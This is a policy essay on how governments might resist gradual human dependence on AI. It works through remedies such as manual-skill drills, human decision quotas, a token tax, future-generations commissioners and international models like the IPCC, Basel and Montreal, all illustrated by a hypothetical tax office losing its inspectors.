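Competition authorities can block mergers, stop a dominant company from favouring its own products, or break it up. Buyers then have an alternative if their supplier doubles its price. Breaking up a company can sacrifice economies of scale, and the process is slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a judge ordered remedies in September 2025. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the world's AI compute would grow almost 400-fold during a case of that length. The main objection is that competition may speed up the loss of human skills. If forty suppliers had competed for the tax office's business, it would probably have bought the software and closed its training school sooner.

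Interoperability means that products from different makers work together, for example by storing tax files in a common format. It makes a legal right to switch supplier more useful. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers such a right and is due to ban switching charges from January 2027. If switching would cost the tax office £5 million, its supplier could overcharge it by up to £1 million a year on a five-year contract before leaving saved any money. If switching cost £500,000, the limit would be £100,000 a year. But software makers would have to agree on common formats and maintain them, which can hold back new features. Moving the files is also the easiest part of switching. The office would still have to retest thousands of returns, because no law can make another company's software treat an unusual return in the same way.

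Public compute means computers that a government pays for and opens to researchers, public offices and small companies. Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol cost about £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, roughly a thousandth of Google's capacity at the end of 2025. Few governments could afford to match the hyperscalers, and a public machine full of Nvidia chips does not weaken Nvidia. But running a model takes much less compute than training one, so a machine of this size could keep an open-weight model available to public offices if a supplier withdrew. The ministry that decided who could use the machine would then gain some of the supplier's former influence.

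### Against dependence

An organisation can preserve a manual procedure by having some staff use it on real cases. The US Navy largely stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s, then resumed the lessons in 2015, partly because it feared attacks on GPS. The tax office's thirty inspectors would cost £1.8 million a year at £60,000 each. Parliament would also have to give up laws that people could not apply by hand, like the deductions of year ten. Kulveit and colleagues similarly propose that AI systems or their outputs should be easy for people to understand, so that people can still work through the law themselves.

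Drills test whether the procedure works and keep more people in practice. When the tax office tested itself in year six, it completed 420 fewer returns in a week without the software, just over half a per cent of a year's output. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often to keep them in practice. But drills may harm the people an organisation serves. If AI helps a doctor find more growths, patients who come on a drill day get a worse examination. For scans, a hospital can avoid this by having the doctor read each one alone before the AI checks it, but this takes longer.

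Buying from several suppliers makes an organisation less dependent on any one of them. The US Air Force split its purchases of fighter engines between two makers from 1984, although it then had to maintain two kinds of engine. This protection can be weaker with AI, because two products may share a model or a data centre. Adding a second supplier also does not help staff keep their skills.

### Reserving decisions and property for people

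Some laws already require human decisions. The EU's data protection rules, for example, restrict when software can make decisions with legal effects entirely by itself. The usual objection is that people will approve whatever the software recommends. An official signing 400 letters in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. A cap of 40 letters would allow twelve minutes, but the office would need ten times as many officials to handle the same number of letters.

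Sahoo would accept that drawback for important government decisions. He argues that people lose the ability to deliberate if they never do it, not that they decide better than AI. A requirement like this makes most sense for a modest number of decisions, such as which groups of taxpayers to investigate. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests and keep up with other AI systems. These would be quicker, but people would then depend on them.

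Kulveit and colleagues also propose restrictions on AI owning assets or taking part in markets. Restricting ownership would stop an AI system from building up wealth that no person could claim. It would disrupt little today, since AI systems generally cannot own property in their own name, and Utah passed a law in 2024 that prevents the state from recognising AI as a legal person. But control matters more than ownership. An AI system that manages a £10 billion pension fund has considerable influence even though the money belongs to pensioners. Banning AI from managing assets would prevent this, but pensioners would lose money if the software invested better than people.

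### The token tax

Taxes on AI revenue could support people who lose their jobs, or subsidise human work in important sectors. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a token tax. AI companies often charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company that billed a customer $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer uses the model. A country without AI companies or data centres would therefore still receive revenue. Small companies would not have to pay.

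A company could understate how many tokens it had sold, partly because models produce hidden reasoning that customers never see. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the count against their own records, though Google would be checking its own sales, since it owns both the models and the data centres. If that check failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model had produced its output. Researchers have not yet worked out how to count tokens from outside or set the standard amounts, so for now governments would need the audits, which companies will resist.

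Companies could avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on their own computers. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, which could help detect a large data centre but probably not an office with a few good graphics cards.

The tax also leaves out much of the automation that worries its supporters. To avoid discouraging investment, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt a chatbot that one business sells to another. An insurer that replaced forty clerks with AI would pay no token tax, while a student with a £20 subscription would pay £2. The tax would therefore not discourage the insurer from replacing the clerks, though economists have good reasons for not taxing what businesses buy from one another.

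Irwin and colleagues prefer to tax tokens rather than computing operations, because a more efficient model might do the same work with half the operations, which would halve the tax. But their tax is a percentage of the bill, so it would also halve if the company passed the whole saving on to customers.

One proposal is for governments to pass a tax on AI profits before they lose the incentive to do so, but to collect it only once those profits reach transformative levels, to protect innovation. By the time the first payment fell due, AI companies would have far more money to campaign for repeal.

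### Evasion

Kulveit and colleagues concede that the more value their proposed limits give up, the stronger the incentive to evade them. Suppose a rule that people must approve every loan costs a bank £100,000 a year, and inspectors catch one offender in ten each year. The fine has to exceed £1 million to make breaking the rule unprofitable. If AI improves until the rule costs the bank £2 million a year, the fine has to exceed £20 million. A fine that was once high enough may therefore become too low, even if the rule stays the same. The bank can also comply in form only, by hiring one clerk who approves every application.

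Governments can enforce some costly limits if they can detect violations. European law restricts how long lorry drivers may drive and requires a device in the cab that records their hours. Some drivers tamper with it, but without it inspectors would have little evidence. A regulator could require banks to record how long a loan officer spent on each application, and test the officer with planted errors. It should expect to raise the fines as AI gets better.

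### When a remedy shifts the burden

Some remedies work as intended but create a weakness elsewhere. An income for everyone, funded by a tax on AI companies, would replace lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also give the state economic leverage over its citizens. Officials could then stop a critic's entire income, whereas before they could only tax the critic's salary.

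Alaska shows a mild form of this. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, facing a budget shortfall, cut it by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend had to compete for money in the budget like other spending. Most Alaskans could manage because they had other income, but people who lived entirely on such a payment could not.

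A government could instead give people shares in AI companies, which would be harder to take back. But people can sell shares. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many sold them cheaply. A ban on selling would prevent this, though people would then depend on the state to keep the ban and enforce their ownership. No source of income is completely secure, so it seems better for people to have a mix of wages, shares and state payments than to rely on any one of them.

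### The commitment problem

A government has a commitment problem when it prefers a long-term policy today but will have reason to abandon it later. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed such problems in 1977. Suppose a programme to keep people able to run the tax system without AI costs £10 million a year for twenty years, or £40 million in each of five four-year terms. The AI then fails, and the programme saves £300 million only if no government has interrupted it. Each government values a pound in its own term at its full worth and a pound in any later term at 20 pence, because other ministers will pay the bill or take the credit.

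| Time of decision | Cost this term | Later costs, at 20% | Total | Benefit, at 20% | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | £0 | £40m | £40m | £60m | Approve |
| Term 1 | £40m | £32m | £72m | £60m | Drop |
| Term 2 | £40m | £24m | £64m | £60m | Drop |
| Term 3 | £40m | £16m | £56m | £60m | Keep |
| Term 4 | £40m | £8m | £48m | £60m | Keep |
| Term 5 | £40m | £0 | £40m | £60m | Keep |

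A government will gladly approve the programme if it starts after the next election. But when the first payment is due, the same ministers would drop it, even if they had been re-elected and had learned nothing new. If the programme survived two terms, later governments would want to finish it because little of the cost would remain. The programme therefore needs the most protection in its early years.

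The programme is still at some risk in later years. If a hospital crisis in the fourth term made that term's £40 million worth £70 million to ministers, the total would rise to £78 million, and they would drop the programme after their predecessors had spent £120 million on it.

Something like this has happened in Wales, despite a law meant to prevent it. BBC News' *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* reports that funding for preventive health measures fell as the health service struggled with urgent cases. In a 2025 report, the Welsh future generations commissioner called this "an act of collective self-sabotage".

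### Budgets, agencies and reviews

In the example, the first government gains £12 million by its own reckoning if it drops the programme, and the second gains £4 million. A device to keep the programme going only has to ensure that, for ministers, the lost votes, lost time or embarrassment from closing it would slightly outweigh that gain.

Protected budgets can be cut only through a special procedure. Sahoo proposes constitutional protection for spending on prevention, with changes only by a supermajority, and admits that money would stay in these budgets even when it was needed for a crisis. California has guaranteed a minimum level of school funding since 1988, but lawmakers can suspend the guarantee with a two-thirds vote and have done so more than once. Someone must also decide which spending counts as prevention, since a protected budget would give every department an incentive to describe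 its work as preventive.

Independent agencies let people who don't face the next election make decisions. Many countries let their central banks set interest rates for this reason. An agency could set the minimum number of inspectors who must be able to work without AI and publish the result of a yearly test. But legislators can close an agency they created. The US Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science. *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*, a comparison of parliamentary bodies that study the future, recounts that a new majority closed the office in the mid-1990s, citing its budget and perceived politicisation.

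Scheduled reviews force a government to look at a slow problem even when nothing dramatic has happened. *Cymru Can The Long View* (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2026) explains that Welsh ministers must publish a report on future trends within 12 months of each election. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes citizens' assemblies on AI and culture that would meet every 18 months, with an extra review whenever an indicator crossed its trigger level. Sahoo recognises that AI would change faster than this, so new kinds of cultural AI would also need permission before release. This requirement would give the assemblies much more power, which developers would probably dislike.

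The timing of a review can matter as much as its quality. Finland's government used to publish its report on the future with little regard for elections. According to *Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann, 2026), ministries are now supposed to publish their assessments about six months before an election, so that parties can use them in their programmes. Senior officials then list the issues the next government will face, in time for the coalition talks.

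### Bodies for future generations

Some countries have gone further and given a person or committee the job of representing future generations. Rose and Hoffmann describe four such institutions, whose powers differ widely. The figures for Israel and Hungary are from before their governments closed or weakened these institutions.

| | Finland | Wales | Israel | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Committee of 17 MPs | Commissioner | Commissioner | Ombudsman |
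| Period | Since 1993 | Since 2016 | 2001–2006 | 2008–2011 |
| Staff | 4 | 27 | Up to 4 | 35 |
| Yearly budget | €70,000 for research, plus staff | £1.6 million | About €400,000 | Just under €1 million |
| Main power | Proposes resolutions to parliament | Makes recommendations that public bodies must answer | Could delay bills | Could suspend some environmentally harmful measures |

Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future answers the government's report on the future and chooses its own research topics. Koskimaa and Raunio (2020), in *Encouraging a longer time horizon*, studied the committee's documents and conducted 14 interviews. From 2000 to 2018, the committee produced 76 publications and 82 statements, only one of which dealt with legislation. Its strongest tool is the resolution. If parliament adopts one, the government must report each year on what it has done in response,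 and the resolution stays in force after an election. But many resolutions are so general that no single ministry is responsible for them.

Koskimaa and Raunio conclude that the committee's influence is mostly indirect. Interviewees thought that ideas from some of its reports had later appeared in government programmes. Four of the six prime ministers appointed between 2000 and the study had been members, and one of them, Juha Sipilä, started policies on subjects he had worked on there. This suggests that membership can shape policy, but politicians who already cared about those subjects may have been more likely to join. Nobody has compared members with similar politicians who did not join.

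In Wales, the Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 requires public bodies to set objectives that contribute to seven national goals. The Future Generations Commissioner and the Auditor General both oversee this work (Minnis 2026, *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*). Public bodies can refuse the Commissioner's recommendations, but they must publish their reasons.

*Fit for the Future?* (2026), an evaluation by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, found mixed progress after ten years of the Future Generations Act. Some public bodies had changed how they planned, while others had given the law little or no thought. Critics complained of the law's "lack of teeth". The Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) adds that public bodies still put short-term budget pressures before long-term thinking.

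The evaluation has limits of its own. Several witnesses told the committee they could not show whether the law had caused a particular decision. The commissioner's office reports that all 2,400 people at its training sessions and events said they had learned something, but this does not show that they acted differently afterwards. However, Rose and Hoffmann credit the office's advice with strengthening requirements for health bodies to plan for prevention. The office spends about £53 for every £1 million that the Welsh public sector spends, which is too little to expect it to transform the whole sector.

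The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee also found that an accounting rule stops the commissioner from saving money for formal reviews of public bodies, which are among the office's most effective tools. The committee wants the next government to consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court, and having parliament appoint and fund the commissioner directly. A government that controls the commissioner's budget can weaken the office without changing the law.

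**Israel.** The commissioner could see most bills, demand information from ministries, and decide how long he needed to assess each bill, which in practice let him delay laws, including urgent budget measures. He rarely used this power, since a simple majority could abolish his office. He and his staff launched 166 legislative initiatives, of which 93 succeeded. An informal threat of delay helped speed up a law that brought disabled children into ordinary schools. The count does not show how many of the 93 would have succeeded without him, but none of the other three bodies has a comparable record in legislation.

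When his term ended in 2006, parliament left the post vacant, contrary to the law, and abolished it in 2010. FDSD, a British charity concerned with democracy and sustainable development, reports that members of parliament objected to the post's cost and its authority to interfere in their work. One complained that an outsider was "determining morally what is good and what is bad".

**Hungary.** The first ombudsman, Sándor Fülöp, concentrated on the environment. In his first 18 months, his office handled 422 complaints and opened 271 investigations. He also prevented a planning change in Budapest that would have covered more land with buildings and roads. Parliament had created the post almost unanimously, and only a two-thirds majority could remove its holder. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's coalition won two-thirds of the seats, and the following year it placed the ombudsman under another commissioner.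 Fülöp resigned in 2012. According to *The Role of the Ombudsman*, from Hungary's Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, parliament still elects his successors by a two-thirds majority, but they can use their main powers only with the other commissioner's agreement.

### Influence and survival

*Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* concludes that influential bodies tend not to last as long as weak ones. Malta's Guardian of Future Generations fits this pattern. It has little power and a budget of €70,000, and all its members resigned in 2015 because they had too few resources to do their job. The government later appointed new members, and the body still exists.

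The evidence for this trade-off is thin, since it rests largely on two powerful bodies that failed. Weak bodies can be short-lived too: Argentina's senate set up a purely advisory commission in mid-2019 and closed it that December. Power seems to put a body at risk mainly when it has few supporters. Central banks have far more power than any of these bodies, and most have lasted, with the support of banks, investors and often finance ministries. The Israeli commission owed its existence largely to one politician, who left politics in 2006.

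A body that protects people's ability to work without AI would need supporters who benefit now. Inspectors, training-school teachers and insurers worried about outages would all have a reason to defend it. Franklin Roosevelt similarly designed American pensions around workers' own contributions, so that workers would feel entitled to them and politicians would not dare to take them away. The danger is that inspectors would defend their jobs even if the country no longer needed them.

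### Binding later generations

Sahoo wants a constitution to protect prevention budgets, but a policy that later governments cannot undo is itself a form of lock-in. His worry that AI systems will go on enforcing outdated values applies to constitutions too. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living and that laws should expire after 19 years. Later voters will know more about AI than today's do, and they may find that the software is reliable and that the money would do more good in hospitals.

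The Israeli commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, had a partial answer. He tried to leave future generations as many choices as possible, rather than decide what they should want, and he opposed decisions that would severely restrict those choices. By this standard, protecting a training school is different from protecting a particular tax rate, because a parliament can close the school quickly but would need years to train new inspectors, if anyone is left to teach them. Funding the school also takes choices away from whoever pays for it, so the argument supports a small school much better than a large one.

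A delay might answer more of the objection than a ban. Suppose any government may close the programme in the earlier example, but the closure takes effect only after the next election. The first government must pay its £40 million whatever it decides. Closing the programme would save its successors £160 million but lose them £300 million. The government values each of those pounds at 20 pence, so it weighs a saving of £32 million against a loss of £60 million and keeps the programme. Governments in every later term would keep it too. But if a government came to believe that the benefit would be only £30 million, it would vote for closure in any term but the last, when there would be no later costs to save. The delay removes the incentive to close the programme to help this year's budget, and still lets voters change their minds.

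A government in a real emergency would have to find the money elsewhere for up to four years. It could also repeal the delay first, unless the constitution protected it, and a large enough majority can change the constitution too, as in Hungary. The rule would work best against ministers who are short of money but don't oppose the programme, like those who drop it in the worked example.

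## Coordination between countries

A parliament can keep its training school for tax inspectors open without another country's help. Thirty inspectors cost £1.8 million a year, and no company will move abroad because of them. The same is true of drills, written procedures and tax laws simple enough for people to apply by hand. If neighbouring countries let their own inspectors disappear, the country that kept some loses nothing and may later be able to help the others train new ones.

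Governments need one another to collect comparable data, supervise suppliers that operate worldwide, and impose limits that would drive business abroad if only one country had them.

### Where one country is not enough

A country that measures only its own people may not notice that they are doing badly. Since 2000 the OECD has given 15-year-olds in dozens of countries the same tests in reading, mathematics and science, known as PISA. German pupils scored below average in the first round. German exams had not shown this, because German teachers set and marked them. The PISA result shocked the country, and its states agreed on common education standards.

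Governments could use the same approach to compare how well professionals work without AI. Tax laws differ too much between countries for tax inspectors to take the same test, but doctors could read the same scans, and engineers could look for errors in the same bridge design.

Suppliers are harder for one country to deal with. A company may have its head office in one country, its data centres in another and its customers in many others. Each regulator sees part of the business, and usually only the home government can make the company change what it does in every country. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. A foreign tax office that relied on either model could have arranged a fallback beforehand, but its government would have had no formal say in the suspension.

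A country needs others to adopt the same limits on AI only when the business affected can move abroad. Suppose a government requires a person to decide every business loan, which adds £2,000 to the cost of lending £1 million. A café will pay its share because it can't easily borrow abroad, but a shipping company will go to a foreign bank. If ten neighbouring countries adopt the rule on the same day, the shipping company has far fewer places to borrow. A government can require people to decide which taxpayers to investigate without such an agreement, because nobody can move a tax investigation to another country.

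Countries have coordinated on earlier problems by assessing the science together, agreeing on standards that national regulators apply, signing a general treaty and tightening it later, and sending inspectors.

### Shared science

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Scientists assess published research for the IPCC, which does none of its own, while governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries line by line. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes this as a balance between scientific credibility, which requires independence from governments, and political legitimacy, which requires their involvement.

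A government that has approved a sentence in an IPCC report can't easily dispute it in a later negotiation, but seeking approval slows the process. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

The IPCC did far more to settle the science of global warming than to change what governments did about it. In 1995 it found a "discernible human influence" on the climate. It said in 2001 that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the recent warming, raised that to very likely in 2007, and called human influence unequivocal in 2021. Yet the world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1990 and 2021.

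The model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) suits slow dependence on AI fairly well, because a scientific panel can start work before anyone has agreed on a danger level. Governments adopted the goal of keeping warming below 2°C only in 2010, 22 years after the IPCC was founded. But the IPCC could draw on the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide readings and more than a century of thermometer records, and nobody has a comparable record of what people can do without AI.

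### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created a similar body for AI in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, four months after its members first met. The Assembly appointed 40 experts to the panel for three-year terms, from all five UN regional groups and from fields including computer science, policy and ethics. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. Members serve in a personal capacity, though the Council on Foreign Relations points out that four of them work mainly for large American technology companies.

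The panel's job is to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, without telling governments what to do. It is not allowed to cover military uses, so it cannot examine whether governments will keep needing human soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues regard that need as one source of ordinary people's leverage.

Unlike the IPCC, the panel reports every year and can publish short briefs in between. Frequent reports suit a fast-moving technology, but they could miss a slow change if each one is compared only with the last. Suppose the share of accountants who can prepare a company's books without AI falls by two percentage points a year, and each yearly survey has a margin of error of three points. The difference between two surveys then has a margin of error of about 4.2 points, so the panel could correctly report no significant change every year for ten years while the share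 fell by 20 points. The panel can avoid this by comparing each result with a fixed early year, but someone else would first have to run the surveys, because the panel's mandate covers only existing research.

**Concentration.** The report's figures for 2025 show how few countries develop AI.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
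| Notable AI models | 59 | 35 | 13 |

The United States had five times China's computing power in these clusters but produced only 1.7 times as many notable models. Epoch AI researchers co-wrote the study that produced the computing figures, so the figures are not an independent check on Epoch's estimates. The panel adds that private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable models, which leaves many decisions about safeguards and release to those companies. It also warns that if income shifts from workers to a few firms and countries, governments that rely on labour taxes may run short of money.

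The panel's two co-chairs went further in a joint message, which expressed their own opinion rather than a finding of the panel. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* quotes their view that concentrated capability is turning into concentrated political power, and that the "sovereignty of most nations is at stake".

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that most countries depend on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". They can gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards, and a supplier country could coerce them by threatening to withdraw computing capacity. The panel suggests that coalitions of countries may have to pool money, data, energy and talent to develop their own AI. Open-weight models would also help because their developers can't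 revoke access to them, but this also means the developers can't stop people from misusing them.

The panel mostly uses "dependence" to mean dependence on other countries. A country could build its own chips, data centres and models, satisfy nearly everything the panel asks for, and still have no one left who can assess a tax return without AI. The *International AI Safety Report*, an earlier assessment that Bengio chairs, also lists dependence among its systemic risks, but its concern is also about suppliers, namely that everyone relies on a small number of model providers.

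The panel reports that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, but nobody has made human oversight a requirement that an inspector could measure. The panel doubts that having a person review work at the end of a process, or at every step, automatically improves the result. It would rather assign people to tasks that involve great uncertainty or ethical judgement, or that software can't yet check. For the tax office, this means having officials decide a few hard cases instead of signing 400 letters a day.

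The panel also considers individual autonomy. It estimates that at least 24 per cent of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, and it warns of dependency and manipulation. If researchers used the same questions to make this estimate in many countries, they would have one of the cultural indicators that Kulveit and colleagues asked for.

### Evidence that comes too late

The panel's best-known warning is about what it calls an evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, "it might be too late". The panel blames the speed of AI development, which makes this a faster version of Collingridge's dilemma. With slow dependence, the evidence comes late because people don't notice that a skill has been lost until someone needs it.

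Most of the panel's suggested remedies, such as harder tests and better monitoring after release, would measure AI systems and not the people who use them. However, the panel criticises the standard ways of measuring capacity in AI, which count investments and training programmes but overlook deliberate efforts to build human capability. It also lists as an evidence gap that studies of AI's effects on people and societies capture snapshots, "but not the cumulative trajectory". This gap matters most for gradual disempowerment, but the panel gives it a few lines near the end of the report.

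One of the panel's comparisons shows how hard the gap will be to fill. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel treats this as evidence that institutions shape AI's effects. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers and the researchers used different methods, so the results might differ even if the two countries were alike. The panel wants national statistical offices to update their methods and get more data from AI developers. Agreeing on common definitions as well would probably do more to address slow-building problems than anything else in the report.

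### The Geneva Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance alongside the panel, as a yearly meeting where governments can discuss AI with companies, researchers and campaigners. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states.

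The meeting produced no commitments. Its outcome was a summary by the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, which appeared in September. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital technology office, the co-chairs saw views converging in four areas:

- AI holds great promise if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks.
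- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so poorer countries need investment and help.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

These points survived partly because hardly anyone could object to them. EJIL: Talk! finds that participants disagreed even about human rights, and that universal access to AI technology was the only theme likely to lead to commitments.

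Access to AI would help poorer countries a great deal, but it would also lead more offices to adopt AI and begin moving from reliance to dependence. The co-chairs' insistence on building capacity as well as access is therefore the most useful part of their summary for governing this slow change. A country that trains people to test and question AI as it buys it will find it easier to reverse its decisions later. Whether those people will also learn to do the work without AI depends on what the training covers, which the four points don't specify.

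The second Dialogue, led by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 and has a harder task than the first. Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the new co-chairs must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a UN review of its digital agreements in September 2027. The panel must present its findings at every Dialogue, so in May it could propose a common measure of unaided human skill. Governments might accept that more easily than a limit on AI, because it would require them only to measure skill.

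### Common standards

Banking supervisors from about a dozen rich countries formed the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt left foreign banks with losses. The committee's standards have no legal force. Members negotiate them by consensus, and each country then writes them into its own rules.

The Basel Committee first agreed, in 1975, how supervisors should divide responsibility for a bank's foreign branches, so that no branch escaped supervision. It set its first common capital requirement, 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets, in 1988. American and British regulators had already agreed on a joint standard in 1987, and other countries had reason to join because their banks wanted to do business in New York and London. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the 1988 rules, most of them without a seat on the committee.

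Countries can also break or delay voluntary standards. In 2014 the Basel Committee's own reviewers judged the European Union's rules "materially non-compliant" in some respects, and the EU faced no penalty. In 2017 the committee agreed a 72.5 per cent floor on banks' own risk estimates and planned to phase it in from 2022, but Britain later delayed the start until 2027.

AI regulators could learn more from the Basel Committee's early years than from its capital rules. They could agree now on which of them examines which part of a global supplier, and on a standard way to run a withdrawal test. They could do both without knowing how much dependence is too much. They could then set a minimum level of unaided skill once several countries had ten years of results. Such a standard would be harder to enforce than the banking rules. Foreign banks had a reason to accept those rules because they wanted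 access to London and New York, but a country with few inspectors left would lose no business by ignoring a standard on skills.

No international body yet does this work for AI. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments linked to the OECD, held a ministerial council in New Delhi in February 2026. Its summary statement (GPAI, 2026) describes its core mission as promoting "human-centric" AI, an aim that a regulator could not apply as a standard. The G7 countries' talks that summer were more practical. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that they produced commitments on child safety and also covered supply-chain security and sharing information about incidents. Work on supply chains could reduce the world's slowly growing dependence on a few chokepoints. Incident sharing deals with sudden failures, so it would miss gradual changes such as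 a tax office slowly losing its inspectors.

### A treaty that tightens

Governments protected the ozone layer in stages. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required richer countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) within about a decade. In 1990 they agreed to stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Every UN member state eventually joined, and the ozone layer is recovering.

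Countries signed the Montreal Protocol before field measurements had confirmed that CFCs were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. They could act this early because they had made the treaty easy to change. Once a chemical is on the list, the parties can speed up its phase-out without another round of ratification. The protocol also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Most importantly, only a few companies made CFCs, and they were developing affordable substitutes.

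The staged approach suits a slow change with no agreed threshold, because countries only have to measure and report in the first stage. The later stages fit less well, because the usual substitute for AI in an office is a person, who costs far more and may no longer have the skill. A country that loses its tax inspectors also mostly harms itself, whereas CFCs released anywhere damaged the ozone layer for everyone. A Montreal-style treaty would therefore make more sense for limits that companies can escape by moving abroad, such as a ban on AI systems owning assets, than for protecting skills.

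The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written the closest thing to a framework treaty on AI. It opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May.

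The convention is not yet in force. The encyclopaedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* says it needs five ratifications, three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU has ratified it but is not a member state, so three members and one other signatory still have to ratify. Even if all four ratified in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until April 2027.

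Each party also chooses how to apply the convention to companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them, the EU will rely on its own AI Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures".

The convention requires its parties to assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each system the hypothetical tax office bought might have passed such an assessment, because none threatened anyone's rights on its own. As it stands, the convention will do much less about harm that builds up across several systems than about a single harmful one. Once it is in force, the parties will hold a regular conference, which could recommend that governments assess the combined effect of all the systems an office uses.

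### Inspection

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras, then compare what they find with what the country has declared. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb, which gives inspectors a definite threshold.

Nuclear inspection works when a country cooperates. In the 1990s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were able to check that South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons. But before the 1991 Gulf War they missed a secret programme in Iraq, partly because their agreement with Iraq had them check mainly the material it declared. The IAEA approved stronger inspection powers in 1997, though each country decides whether to accept them. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. The IAEA could report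 the problem, but other governments had to decide how to respond.

This model fits slow dependence the worst of the four. Inspectors could count advanced chips fairly well, because few factories make them and satellites can photograph the largest data centres. But no number of chips marks the point at which a society depends too heavily on AI, and the same chips could run software that trains inspectors or replaces them. Most countries also have little reason to send inspectors to check whether a neighbour's officials can still do their jobs.

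Inspection would suit an agreement to slow the development of the most powerful AI. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that could lead towards such an agreement. The letter, as quoted by Fortune, argues that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The letter argues that no single company or country can slow development alone, and that governments should have the means to do so ready in case they need them.

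The signatories are worried about AI that automates AI research, a danger that could grow within months. Their proposal would still help a little with slower dangers. Regulators who knew where the world's advanced chips were, and who was using them, could track the concentration of computing power much more accurately than Epoch AI can from sales figures. If governments slowed frontier development, institutions would have longer to study each generation of AI before the next one arrived. But tax offices could still adopt existing models, which are already good enough to leave a training school without students.

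## Why states struggle to agree

Governments can fail to reach an agreement even when they all want it. Most of the obstacles are worse when a danger builds up slowly than when it is sudden.

### What gets in the way

Free riding means enjoying the results of other people's effort without contributing. Suppose each of ten countries can pay 1 to enforce a ban on AI systems owning assets, and each payment brings all ten a benefit of 0.3. A payment produces 3 in total, but the country that makes it gets only 0.3 back, so none pays. Countries can have reason to pay when a threat is sudden, if each believes its own contribution will prevent the disaster. They rarely have that reason when the threat builds slowly, because no single year's payment determines the outcome.

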